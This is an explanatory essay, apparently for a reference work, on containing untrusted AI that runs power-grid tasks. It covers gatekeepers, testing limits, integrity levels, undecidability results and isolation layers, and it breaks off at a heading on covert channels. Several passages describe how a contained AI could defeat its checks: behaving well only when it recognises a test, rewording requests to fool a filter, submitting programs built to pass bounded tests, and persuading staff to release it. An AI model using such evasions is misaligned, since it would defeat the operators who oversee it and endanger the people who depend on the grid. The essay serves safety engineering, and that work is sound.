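# Containing powerful AI in critical infrastructure, and whether its limits can be guaranteed

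## What it means to contain an AI that runs infrastructure

Containing an AI system means keeping its effects within set limits, whatever the system tries to do. Most early work on containment concerned laboratories, where researchers want to study a program they do not trust. A newer proposal would extend containment to infrastructure. An AI too powerful to trust in general would do one narrow job, such as balancing a power grid or planning repairs to it, within limits that engineers have either proved will hold or built to hold. How well this can work depends a good deal on the machinery that carries out the AI's commands.

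### The grid and its commands

Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health and safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. Power grids and water systems are standard examples. The computers and networks that run the physical equipment are called operational technology, to distinguish them from office IT. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency, explains that operational technology differs from IT largely because its logic acts directly on the physical world. A faulty command to a substation, for example, can open a circuit breaker.

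These control systems once sat on their own networks, with specialised hardware. Utilities have since connected them to business systems and added remote access, so nobody can assume any longer that they are out of reach. David Dalrymple, who founded a research programme on safety guarantees at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, observed in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that links in grids and water systems have moved from dedicated wires to the internet.

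Generators must produce electricity at the moment customers use it, because storing large amounts is still expensive. *Reliability Primer* (2024), from the US energy regulator FERC, explains what happens when supply and demand don't match. American grids run at 60 cycles a second. Surplus generation pushes the frequency up and a shortage pulls it down. If it falls far enough, automatic systems disconnect whole groups of customers to save the rest. Machinery makes the first corrections. The momentum of heavy spinning turbines resists the change, and a governor on each generator adjusts its drive within a fraction of a second. The sudden loss of one large generator in Kentucky can cause a dip in frequency from Miami to Toronto, and the other generators respond before any operator can act.

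Power lines also have limits. The heat in a conductor grows with the square of the current, and a hot line stretches and sags, sometimes far enough to touch a tree. Engineers therefore give each line a thermal rating, the most it can safely carry, which may change with the season. Many lines also have a higher emergency rating that applies for only two or four hours. Operators cannot use a valve to reduce the flow on a heavily loaded line, as they could with a pipe, because electricity spreads over every path open to it.

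Equipment also fails without warning, so operators run the grid to survive the loss of its single most important generator or line, a rule called N-1. After such a loss, the remaining equipment must stay within its emergency ratings, and operators have at most 30 minutes to return the system to a state in which it could take the next-worst loss. They therefore leave some capacity idle on purpose. The last layer is the protective relay, a device that measures current and voltage and automatically trips a circuit breaker when the readings go out of bounds. Cutting off an overloaded line protects it, but the power it was carrying shifts at once to neighbouring lines, which can turn a single fault into a cascade.

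Suppose a power line rated at 100 MW feeds a town, some other customers and a battery site where an AI controls the charging rate. The town and other customers draw between 60 and 80 MW, depending on the hour, which leaves 20 to 40 MW for charging. If the AI charges at 40 MW while other demand is 60 MW, the line is at its limit. If that demand then rises to 80 MW and the AI changes nothing, the line carries 120 MW. At constant voltage, the conductor then produces 44 per cent more heat than at its rating, because heating rises with the square of the current (1.2 squared is 1.44). Either the line sags or a relay disconnects it and the town loses power.

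The example leaves out voltage, stability and the rest of the network, but it has a real counterpart. PSAL's *ARIA SAGEflex*, an Oxford research project, is about coordinating millions of batteries, electric vehicles and heat pumps in Great Britain. Central control of so many devices is infeasible. The researchers prefer to use a group of AI controllers that learn by trial and error, but grid operators remain unconvinced because this approach has no safety guarantees.

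### Containment and its two objects

An AI that misjudged the evening demand and an AI that wanted a blackout could send a battery site the same command, causing an overload. Alignment, the effort to give AI systems good aims, addresses only the second case, because the first is a failure of competence. Containment is supposed to stop the overload in both cases.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, define containment as the barriers that prevent an unsafe system from doing things like falsifying its tests, gaining resources or planting copies of itself. They contrast it with two kinds of alignment work: value learning, in which a system learns what humans value and furthers it, and corrigibility, in which a system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist their efforts. They write that a system with both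 properties would not need containment, but that developers are very unlikely to build one on the first try.

Ordinary access control is also insufficient, because it determines only who may give a command. The battery AI is authorized to set the charging rate, so it can overload the line without exceeding its permissions.

Human supervision fails for different reasons. FERC notes that stability problems on a grid can develop in anything from milliseconds to minutes, which is sometimes too fast for a person to react. Supervisors also rely on the readings on their screens, and NIST warns that an attacker might send operators false information, either to hide a change or to provoke them into a harmful action. A watchful engineer is a useful layer in any scheme, but a limit counts as containment only if it also holds when the engineer is slow, absent or deceived.

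Such a scheme has two things to restrict. The first is what the AI can reach, including networks, machines and people. Restricting this is called isolation. At the battery site, the AI might run on a computer whose only outward connection is an action interface, which is a fixed list of commands. Here the only command is a single number that sets the charging rate. Even perfect isolation of this kind would not prevent the 120 MW overload, because the AI can cause it with that number alone.

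So the scheme must also restrict what the permitted actions can do. A device between the AI and the batteries might refuse any charging rate that would push total demand above 100 MW. That device is useless if the AI can tamper with the meter it reads or the rating stored in its memory. More generally, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) explains that checking an AI's outputs alone is not enough, because physical safety depends on what happens in the environment, and stating it precisely requires a mathematical model of that environment. For example, whether a charging rate of 40 MW is safe depends on what else is on the line.

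### Bounding a deployment

A bounded deployment uses an AI for one defined job and limits what it may act on, how far, how fast and for how long. The first limit is authority, which determines whether the AI may only advise, act once a person approves, or act alone, and which equipment it may act on.

The range of action is the largest step the AI can take. A 20 MW cap on charging would make an overload impossible at any demand between 60 and 80 MW, but it would leave half the spare capacity unused whenever demand is at its lowest. Limiting speed instead can recover some of that capacity. If the charging rate may rise by no more than 1 MW a minute, the climb from 20 to 40 MW takes twenty minutes, long enough for a person or a simpler machine to intervene.

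Duration is how long the AI keeps its authority before someone has to renew it. It also matters for the hardware, since a load that a power line can carry for two hours may damage it over a day. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the result. An operator can stop the charging in seconds, but not a fire that starts when a sagging line touches a tree.

Making one of these limits stricter can allow another to be looser. For example, a wide range of action is easier to accept when changes are slow and reversible. In the battery case, an engineer could write nearly all of the limits as numbers on one page, which perhaps makes it too easy an example.

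A harder case is an AI that plans and orders repairs on power lines. It decides which lines to take out of service and when, which trees to cut, and which ageing transformers to replace. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report on the failure that cut power to much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, lists lines touching trees among the common factors in large blackouts going back decades. The AI can therefore cause harm by omission. If it never sends anyone to trim the trees along a stretch of line, the mistake may go unnoticed until the line sags into them on a hot afternoon the following summer. Each line taken out of service for repair also uses up some of the margin that N-1 is meant to protect.

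The repair AI also acts through people, by giving them instructions in words. Babcock and colleagues worried that the actions that release a contained AI can look harmless, especially to people who don't understand the significance of a technical step such as plugging something in. They were thinking of laboratory staff and bystanders, but a repair crew with a work order is in much the same position, except that the crew is also expected to follow the instructions as part of its job.

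| Limit on | Charging batteries | Ordering line repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Sets one number | Directs crews, outages and purchases |
| Range of action | Zero to a fixed number of megawatts | Any line, tree or transformer in the district |
| Speed | Effects within seconds | Effects after days or months |
| Duration | A night's charging | Several seasons |
| Reversibility | Charging stops on command | Often poor: large transformers take long to replace |

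### From confined programs to untrusted planners

The problem of containing a program predates powerful AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be certain that it cannot pass the data back to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. The program could encode the data in the bill for its services. It could also vary the balance between computing and disk use, so that another program on the same machine could read the message from the changes in performance. Lampson called paths like the second, which nobody intended to carry information, covert channels. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson dismissed this rule as "quite impractical".

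Lampson treats confinement as a constraint that someone imposes on a program when it runs, rather than a property of the program, so it makes sense to talk of containing an AI whose inner workings nobody understands. He also mentioned, but set aside, the possibility that a program might harm its customer by not doing what its owner had advertised. There seemed to be no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program, although the customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence for a claim. Such evidence would be little help to a town that had lost power. The infrastructure proposals address this second problem, of programs that don't do what they are supposed to.

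Writers on superintelligence later applied the same idea to machines smarter than the people confining them, and called it AI boxing. Early assessments were pessimistic. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, staged role-plays in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. Babcock and colleagues treat these as informal evidence that the people guarding the AI are a weak point.

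Their own guidelines treated boxing as a branch of computer security and graded containment by the burden it imposes. Light containment uses firewalls, virtual machines and similar tools that researchers will tolerate. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as specialised hardware or real-time outside supervision. Heavy containment is for systems that might find any flaw, and could limit an AI to answering a few yes-or-no questions. They had reason to distrust light containment, because critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined. Heavy containment would make anyone who adopted it fall behind in a competitive field. They agreed with the sceptics that containment was not a long-term solution, only a tool for testing and developing systems with sounder aims.

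Using a contained AI to run part of a grid for years therefore requires more of containment than the engineers working on it would promise in 2017. The idea is less outlandish than it sounds, because the AI needs to output so little. An AI that controls battery charging needs to give hardly more than a handful of yes-or-no answers, which would severely limit a research assistant.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple published as davidad in December 2022, set out a plan for using untrusted AI. The plan separated three activities: modelling the world and learning what people want from it, planning with that model, and acting in real time. Powerful AI would speed up the search for a proof that a plan was safe, but its abilities could affect only how much work the checking took, not whether the checking was correct. Controllers with a short time horizon and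 a single task would do the detailed work.

Eric Drexler, who is also associated with the idea, stressed in *The Open Agency Model* that such a scheme describes roles, and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of them. A system given a narrow job could therefore still have broad capabilities.

Dalrymple expected that if one of the plan's assumptions failed, the failure would show before deployment, and the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. A commenter on the post was less sure, because anything able to find a policy that satisfies the theorem also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. This is a good objection, since a strong search might find a gap in the model behind the proof, and the proof would still go through.

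### Why infrastructure became the favoured case

The 2022 plan was meant to carry humanity through the most dangerous period of AI development, a goal that went far beyond electricity. By 2024 Dalrymple regarded the draft as largely outdated, and ARIA was funding a successor built around a gatekeeper, which checks the AI's actions against a world model and a safety rule before allowing them. The successor needed a setting where it could be shown to work.

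Dalrymple listed criteria for a good first application. Scientists should already understand the phenomenon, and the main difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Small differences in starting conditions should not overwhelm the prediction. People should be avoiding automation because they cannot trust it, and there should be an existing method to beat. Dispatching power in real time, with storage and renewable supply, meets these criteria well. The laws that govern how current divides among lines are not in dispute, and operators already have models, ratings and procedures to compare a new system against.

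Reliability is also worth a lot of money. ARIA (2024) puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion over 2022/3, while Dalrymple's *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025) puts it at over £3 billion a year. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but saving a few per cent of either would be a large sum. Part of the cost arises because operators do not know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so as a precaution they keep fossil-fuel plants running in reserve even when renewable power is plentiful.

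Blackouts cost even more. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal did damage estimated in the billions of euros and led to at least eight deaths. Dalrymple suggested that AI could help prevent such events by timing battery charging better. He also suggested it could detect early signs of transformer failure like those that may have preceded the substation fire that closed Heathrow airport for a day that spring. The Spanish authorities were still investigating the cause of the blackout when he wrote, so his suggestion about battery charging was conjecture.

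Another reason is cultural. Engineers in these industries are used to demands for proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points to the certification of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and argues that AI systems of comparable importance should meet standards at least as strict. A chatbot company can release a product that is probably safe and patch it later, but a grid operator who did the same would put other people's electricity supply at risk.

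ARIA has since turned to cybersecurity for its first demonstrations, though energy balancing remains among the intended uses. The new edition of *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) attributes the change partly to the speed of AI progress. The repair planner fits the 2024 criteria less well. Good maintenance is valuable, and the physics of a sagging line is as well understood as that of a charging battery, but the growth of trees, the weather and the conduct of repair crews are not as well understood.

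## What counts as a guarantee

An engineer who calls the battery site "guaranteed safe" could mean that it has run for a year without an overload, that a statistician has calculated an upper limit on how often overloads will happen, or that somebody has proved that no command from the AI can cause one. As the National Research Council observed in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a safety claim is useful only if it is explicit about which respects and conditions it covers.

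An explicit claim about containment states the property that will hold, the assumptions behind it, the range of AI behaviour it covers and the period for which it is valid. For the battery site, the claim might be that the line will never carry more than 100 MW for longer than a second, whatever charging rates the AI requests, provided that the meter is accurate and the batteries respond to commands at once. It would be valid until the line's rating next changes. If the engineer leaves out the property, people will assume that the town cannot lose power, although a storm could still bring the line down. If she leaves out the range of behaviour, they may be relying on a trial in which the AI happened never to request more than 25 MW. The period is easy to forget, but a limit that is correct for the winter rating may be too high in July.

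### Tests, distributions and proofs

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees by how many hostile scenarios they cover. Empirical guarantees cover the inputs somebody has tried. Distributional guarantees cover a stated spread of inputs, such as evenings when demand follows the pattern of the past five years. Universal guarantees cover every action the AI could send. To obtain one, the prover assumes that the AI can output anything its interface allows and has no other route to the outside world.

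This ranking measures only coverage. A proof that the charging rate never exceeds 40 MW holds in every case, but the 120 MW overload could still happen because the proof does not cover the other customers' 80 MW. A year of readings of the line's temperature would be weaker evidence about a more useful property.

Several recent tools give distributional bounds for language models. Moon and Varshney mention BEAVER, which computes a sound bound on how often a model's output breaks a rule such as not leaking personal data, and C³LLM, which puts a confidence interval on the risk in a whole conversation. Such bounds hold only while the inputs keep coming from the same source, and a safety device can itself change that source. Suppose a statistical filter blocks suspicious charging requests, and engineers have tuned it on past requests so that it rarely misses a bad one. *What Can Be Enforced?*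 (Ray, 2026) shows that this tuning yields a valid certificate from a finite sample if the stream of requests is fixed, although sometimes the only setting that qualifies blocks everything. But an AI whose request is refused may ask for something different next time, and then engineers can no longer tell from the old records how the filtered system will behave. A guarantee based on harmless requests also doesn't extend to an AI that rewords its requests to fool the filter.

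Dalrymple and colleagues accept several forms of guarantee. The strictest is a proof that the system always meets its safety specification, relative to a model of the world. They also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where nobody can find a proof, they would accept an estimate of such a bound that converges on the correct value as computing power grows. This last form is the weakest guarantee, because the estimate may still be too low at any given time.

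Proofs also have weaknesses, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) named two in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product itself. Checking every step by computer has made mistakes in proofs much rarer, but it does not guard against a wrong description.

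### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose that each trial of a system fails with the same small probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in *n* trials is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula with which Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, began their analysis for NASA in 1993. To find out what *n* clean trials rule out with 95 per cent confidence, set the chance of a clean run to 5 per cent:

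(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p* the left side is about e^(−*np*), so *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the battery AI runs for a thousand nights without an overload, the true rate could still be three nights in a thousand, or about one a year.

Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, showing that takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli reached a similarly impractical figure with a different calculation. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy under test, or 114 years with ten thousand copies.

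Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t*. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer must therefore first watch a billion hours without a failure. Anyone who needs a million hours but can test for only a thousand must already more or less believe, before testing, that the program will run for a million.

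The same arithmetic applies to an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, who wrote that if an autonomous car drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. A car that fails exactly that often has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so "probably" here means 63 per cent confidence. Reaching 95 per cent would take three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, which would make the earlier miles weaker evidence of future safety.

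Fixing faults during testing helps less than one might hope. In the test record of a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total time on test rose nearly twelvefold. Frequent faults turn up early, leaving many rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free hours restarts after every change, including retraining an AI, which is a much larger change than fixing a bug.

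Butler and Finelli did find that testing could work for one kind of system, a slow one whose decisions a computer can try out quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that makes ten decisions a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that makes a single decision a day needs only 1.3 years. On these figures, the repair planner looks like a better candidate than the battery AI. But each of its tests would need a simulated district of trees, weather and repair crews, and some way of marking the answer when the consequences may take years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noticed the general pattern. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the doubt was now whether the test rig and the program that marks the results could be trusted.

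All this holds only if the failure probability is the same in testing and in use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a deceptive AI might recognise features found only in the test environment and behave well only there. Three billion hours without a failure would then be evidence only of how the AI behaves during tests.

If two redundant devices each fail once in a thousand demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. But experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task found much smaller gains, according to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 survey. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make the other fail too. Two AI checkers built on the same underlying model would presumably have even more in common.

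### Integrity levels

Industry has to certify equipment anyway. According to Ladkin's *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011), the main international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, dates from the late 1990s and covers almost everything except avionics and medical equipment. Its approach is to quantify risk and reduce it to an acceptable level, whereas the older practice was to look for everything that could go dangerously wrong and fix it.

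The standard assigns a safety integrity level, or SIL, to a safety function, meaning a specific protective job such as cutting off the charging when the line is full. Its targets depend on how often the function has to act, and the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the dividing line at once a year. The table shows the target bands listed by another manufacturer, PR electronics, and how long a failure-free run the 3/*n* rule requires to reach the lenient end of each band.

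| Level | Failures per demand, if demands are rare | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

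Measuring even the lowest level for frequent use would take 34 years at a single site, so for software a SIL is hardly ever a measured failure rate. ABB, which sells such equipment, says a function must also meet requirements on its architecture and on how its makers designed and built it. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that engineers who use the standard still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL shows about the reliability achieved. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, although another part states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

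The figures for rare demands are more encouraging. A laboratory can run 30,000 trials of a simple cut-off device in a reasonable time, but it can't test the AI in any comparable way. That is a good reason to make the integrity claim about the device and claim as little as possible about the AI.

However, an AI that keeps trying to exceed its limits makes the device act more often. Suppose the device fails once in 10,000 demands. At one demand a year, it would fail about once in 10,000 years. If the AI asks for too much power a hundred times a day, and each request carries the same chance of failure, the device will fail between three and four times a year. The device is as reliable per demand as before, but the engineers who certified it had a different range of AI behaviour in mind.

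### How small risks add up

Even at a failure rate of one in a million per site per day, an operator with 1,000 sites should expect about 3.65 failures over ten years (3.65 million site-days). If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 97 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini used the same reasoning to defend aviation's billion-hour target against the charge that it is absurdly strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each needs its own allowance. Failure rates add up within a single safety function too. In *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, Schneider Electric tells its customers to add the hourly rates of dangerous failure for every part in the chain and compare the total with the limit.

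To keep the chance of any failure in the whole fleet to 1 per cent over ten years, each battery site could fail at most about 2.7 times in a billion days, or roughly once in nine billion hours. This is almost nine times as strict as the toughest end of SIL 4. To demonstrate this rate by testing, the operator would have to run all 1,000 sites without a failure for 3,000 years.

A thousand sites running the same AI model share its faults, so they can fail together. The expected number of failures is the same as if the sites failed independently, but instead of three or four incidents scattered over a decade, the operator might see none for years and then have hundreds of sites fail on one unusual evening. That is far worse for a grid, because operators hold little more reserve than they need to cover the loss of their largest single generator or line.

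### The argument that containment is impossible

A proof avoids this arithmetic because it covers every case without anyone having to wait for it. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that a proof is not possible for a superintelligence either. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, the problem of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. No program can do this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, looping for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops", so that the prediction is wrong either way.

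The argument about containment then goes as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine is a program *R* that takes in the state of the world *D* and acts on the world through its output.
2. Containing it requires a control program that blocks *R* whenever running it on *D* would harm people, and allows it otherwise.
3. The control program therefore needs a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and always answers correctly.
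4. *R* may be arbitrarily complex. It can simulate any computer program on any input, and at least one of the operations available to it harms people.
5. No procedure can do what Harm must do for every such *R* and *D*.
6. So nobody can build the control program.

The fifth step uses the halting problem. For any program *T* and input *I*, we can write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then performs the harmful operation. HaltHarm harms people if and only if *T* stops on *I*. A procedure that could always determine whether HaltHarm is harmful could therefore always determine whether *T* stops, and Turing showed that no procedure can do that.

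This reduction is correct. Iyad Rahwan, one of the team, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that in practice it "makes the containment algorithm unusable". But the paper allows that approximate methods might decide whether a machine is harmful with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". For an engineer this is a large concession, since every integrity level in the table above is a small, positive error rate.

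The first published objections were to the requirement in step 4 that *R* could be any program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anyone can predict. Engineers can reason about one particular program even though no method works for all of them, just as mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also build an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

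Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accepted that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but thought it useless for a machine meant to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right about such a machine, but the task of charging batteries behind a 100 MW line is much closer to scheduling trains.

Their own illustration now supports the other side. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols before stopping, within a class of very small programs. In 2021 the case of five-state machines was still open, because about 40 machines seemed to run for ever but nobody had proved that they did. The bbchallenge Collaboration has now settled the case. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes its proof, which has 27,274 computer-checked lines and establishes whether each machine on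 the list stops. The general problem is still undecidable, but people can keep solving instances of it, with increasing effort.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same contrast to design. No procedure can check every possible finished model, but developers can build systems from operations already proved sound and force every run to stop after a finite number of steps. Nobody has yet built a highly capable AI this way, so for existing systems the more useful replies concern the container.

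### Three ways round the theorem

A container can block any program that nobody has proved safe. Under the definition in step 2, it fails if it blocks even one harmless program. Engineers accept some unnecessary blocking. Linux, for example, includes a verifier for small programs that extend the core of the operating system, and it rejects every program it cannot prove safe, including some safe ones.

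*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that such a gatekeeper needs a checkable list containing every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. Other programs may be on the list or not. The paper also shows that a sound gatekeeper cannot certify every safe program. It does this by constructing a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper can never certify this program, so the program searches forever and does no harm. It is therefore safe, but the gatekeeper still has to reject it. The program is about as long as the gatekeeper's own checking program.

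Nobody needs to run that program, but crude lists also exclude useful programs. In Pérez-Acle's experiments on tiny finite systems, the simplest safe list accepted only systems that contained no forbidden operation anywhere. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the permitted systems with three states and only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Whether refusal is acceptable depends on the job. The battery AI can go without charging for an hour, but an AI that keeps supply and demand in balance can't do nothing while it waits for a proof.

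Some other recent impossibility results have less force against a gatekeeper that refuses whatever it cannot verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a verifier must either miss some genuine guarantees or issue false certificates. A cautious gatekeeper is already designed to miss some. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all of an AI's rule-abiding actions once their complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces them, is high enough. The paper's theorem is narrower. It shows that a verifier cannot prove the combined statement "this action complies and its complexity exceeds *n*" when *n* is large. The obstacle is proving the complexity, as in Gregory Chaitin's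 older result, and a verifier that only has to show compliance can skip that step. For example, a very long and irregular record of meter readings is complex in this sense, but adding 25 MW to the last entry is still easy.

Another reply is to limit the time and memory that a program may use. Anyone can then find out whether the program will do harm within *T* steps by running it in isolation for *T* steps, but this can take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be substantially faster on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, which makes any early verdict wrong. He tested eight checkers. The one that simulated the full run was right every time, while each of the faster ones was wrong about the program written to defeat it at every time limit he tested. Limiting memory doesn't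 make the problem any easier in principle, because a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states.

Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every unsafe one that he could classify. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This is less reassuring for containment, because a contained AI may deliberately look for unsafe programs that the test misses. It could write a program that checks each even number above 2 in turn and opens a circuit breaker if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody has proved the conjecture, and the program passed every test of up to a million steps.

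For infrastructure, the most useful reply is to check the action and ignore the program that chose it. When the battery AI requests 25 MW, a gate adds the current demand and compares the total with 100 MW. The result is the same whether the AI arrived at 25 by forecasting or by testing Goldbach's conjecture. This also works against HaltHarm, because its harmful operation would have to reach the gate as a request, which the gate could refuse without having predicted it. Retraining the AI does not invalidate the check, because the check does not refer to the AI's code.

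This works only if the gate can recognise a bad action, which for anything more complex than one power line requires a model of what the action will do. Ray describes exactly which rules such a gate can enforce. They must permit at least something, and the gate must be able to determine from the actions so far, with the memory it has, whether the sequence is still acceptable. Undecidability can return if the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up, because no algorithm can then determine in general whether a rule is trivial. Ray identifies a simpler class of rules for which an algorithm can always determine this, though it may need a lot of computation, which is a reason to keep the rules simple.

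### What the theorem still rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues started from the idea that experts might study a confined superintelligence and then decide whether to release it. The theorem does rule out a general test that could always determine correctly, for any AI, whether it will ever do harm once it is free to run any program. A gate on the AI's actions can't replace such a test, because releasing the AI means removing the gate.

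It also rules out a perfect inspector of code, which matters whenever an AI's action is itself a program. If the battery AI may send only a number, the gate can check it. If the AI may also rewrite the software in the site's protective relays, each output is a program that will go on running, and the inspector must again refuse some good software, run everything under supervision, or make mistakes. An operator can therefore lose a guarantee just by expanding the list of commands the AI may send.

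Secrecy is even harder to guarantee than a ban on some act, because a forbidden act can at least be caught when it happens. Pérez-Acle considers a program that must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds, and shows that no procedure can reliably confirm that such a program complies, or that it leaks. If the program is run once with each secret and only one run has published a figure, the other may have stopped, which would reveal the secret, or it may just be slow. The result assumes an observer who ignores timing, so it does not cover the covert channels that worried Lampson.

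Duties to act raise the same problem. Take the promise "every report of an overgrown tree will eventually bring a crew". No finite record can confirm it, because new reports keep arriving, or refute it, because a late crew may still come. Changing "eventually" to "within 24 months" at least makes a breach visible once that time has passed. Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require something that the program visibly does, such as recording an approval before it changes anything. For the repair planner, that could mean booking a crew and a date for every stretch of line before it may take any line out of service.

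## Isolating the AI behind a verified interface

A gate that checks the battery AI's requests does no good if the AI can reach the batteries some other way. Isolation is meant to block those other routes. Engineers usually build it in layers so that a flaw in one does not free the AI, and each layer rests on its own assumptions.

### From sandbox to one-way link

A sandbox is a set of rules that an operating system applies to one program, such as which files it may open and which network addresses it may contact. The program still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls all access to the machine, with every other program, so a flaw in the kernel can undo the sandbox. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that came to light in April 2026 after nearly a decade and allowed an ordinary program to gain full control of the machine.

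A hypervisor gives the AI a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the AI takes over that operating system, it still controls only the simulated computer. This works as long as the hypervisor has no exploitable flaws, but the hypervisor usually runs on the same processor as the AI, which makes leaks more likely.

Engineers can also give the AI separate hardware, so that only a few wires connect it to the rest of the site. They then have to assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware or added to it. Secure enclaves, which chip makers sell for use with AI, serve a different purpose. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that an enclave shields the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine, mainly to prevent theft. Containment has to do nearly the reverse and shield everything else from the code.

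An air gap is the absence of any network connection. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), many supposedly air-gapped systems are connected now and then, often by a USB stick carrying a software update. Babcock and colleagues write that even a perfect air gap does not stop an AI from tampering with the monitoring systems and hardware on its own side. The battery AI cannot work behind an air gap anyway, because it needs fresh meter readings and has to send out a charging rate.

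A one-way data link solves only part of this problem. It is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can produce a reply. An operator could send meter readings to the AI over such a link, and the AI could not use it to attack the meter. But the charging rate has to travel back over a second link, and the two links form a loop. The batteries' protection then depends on the software that receives the charging rate. The repair planner's output goes back through people.

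### Channels that nobody designed

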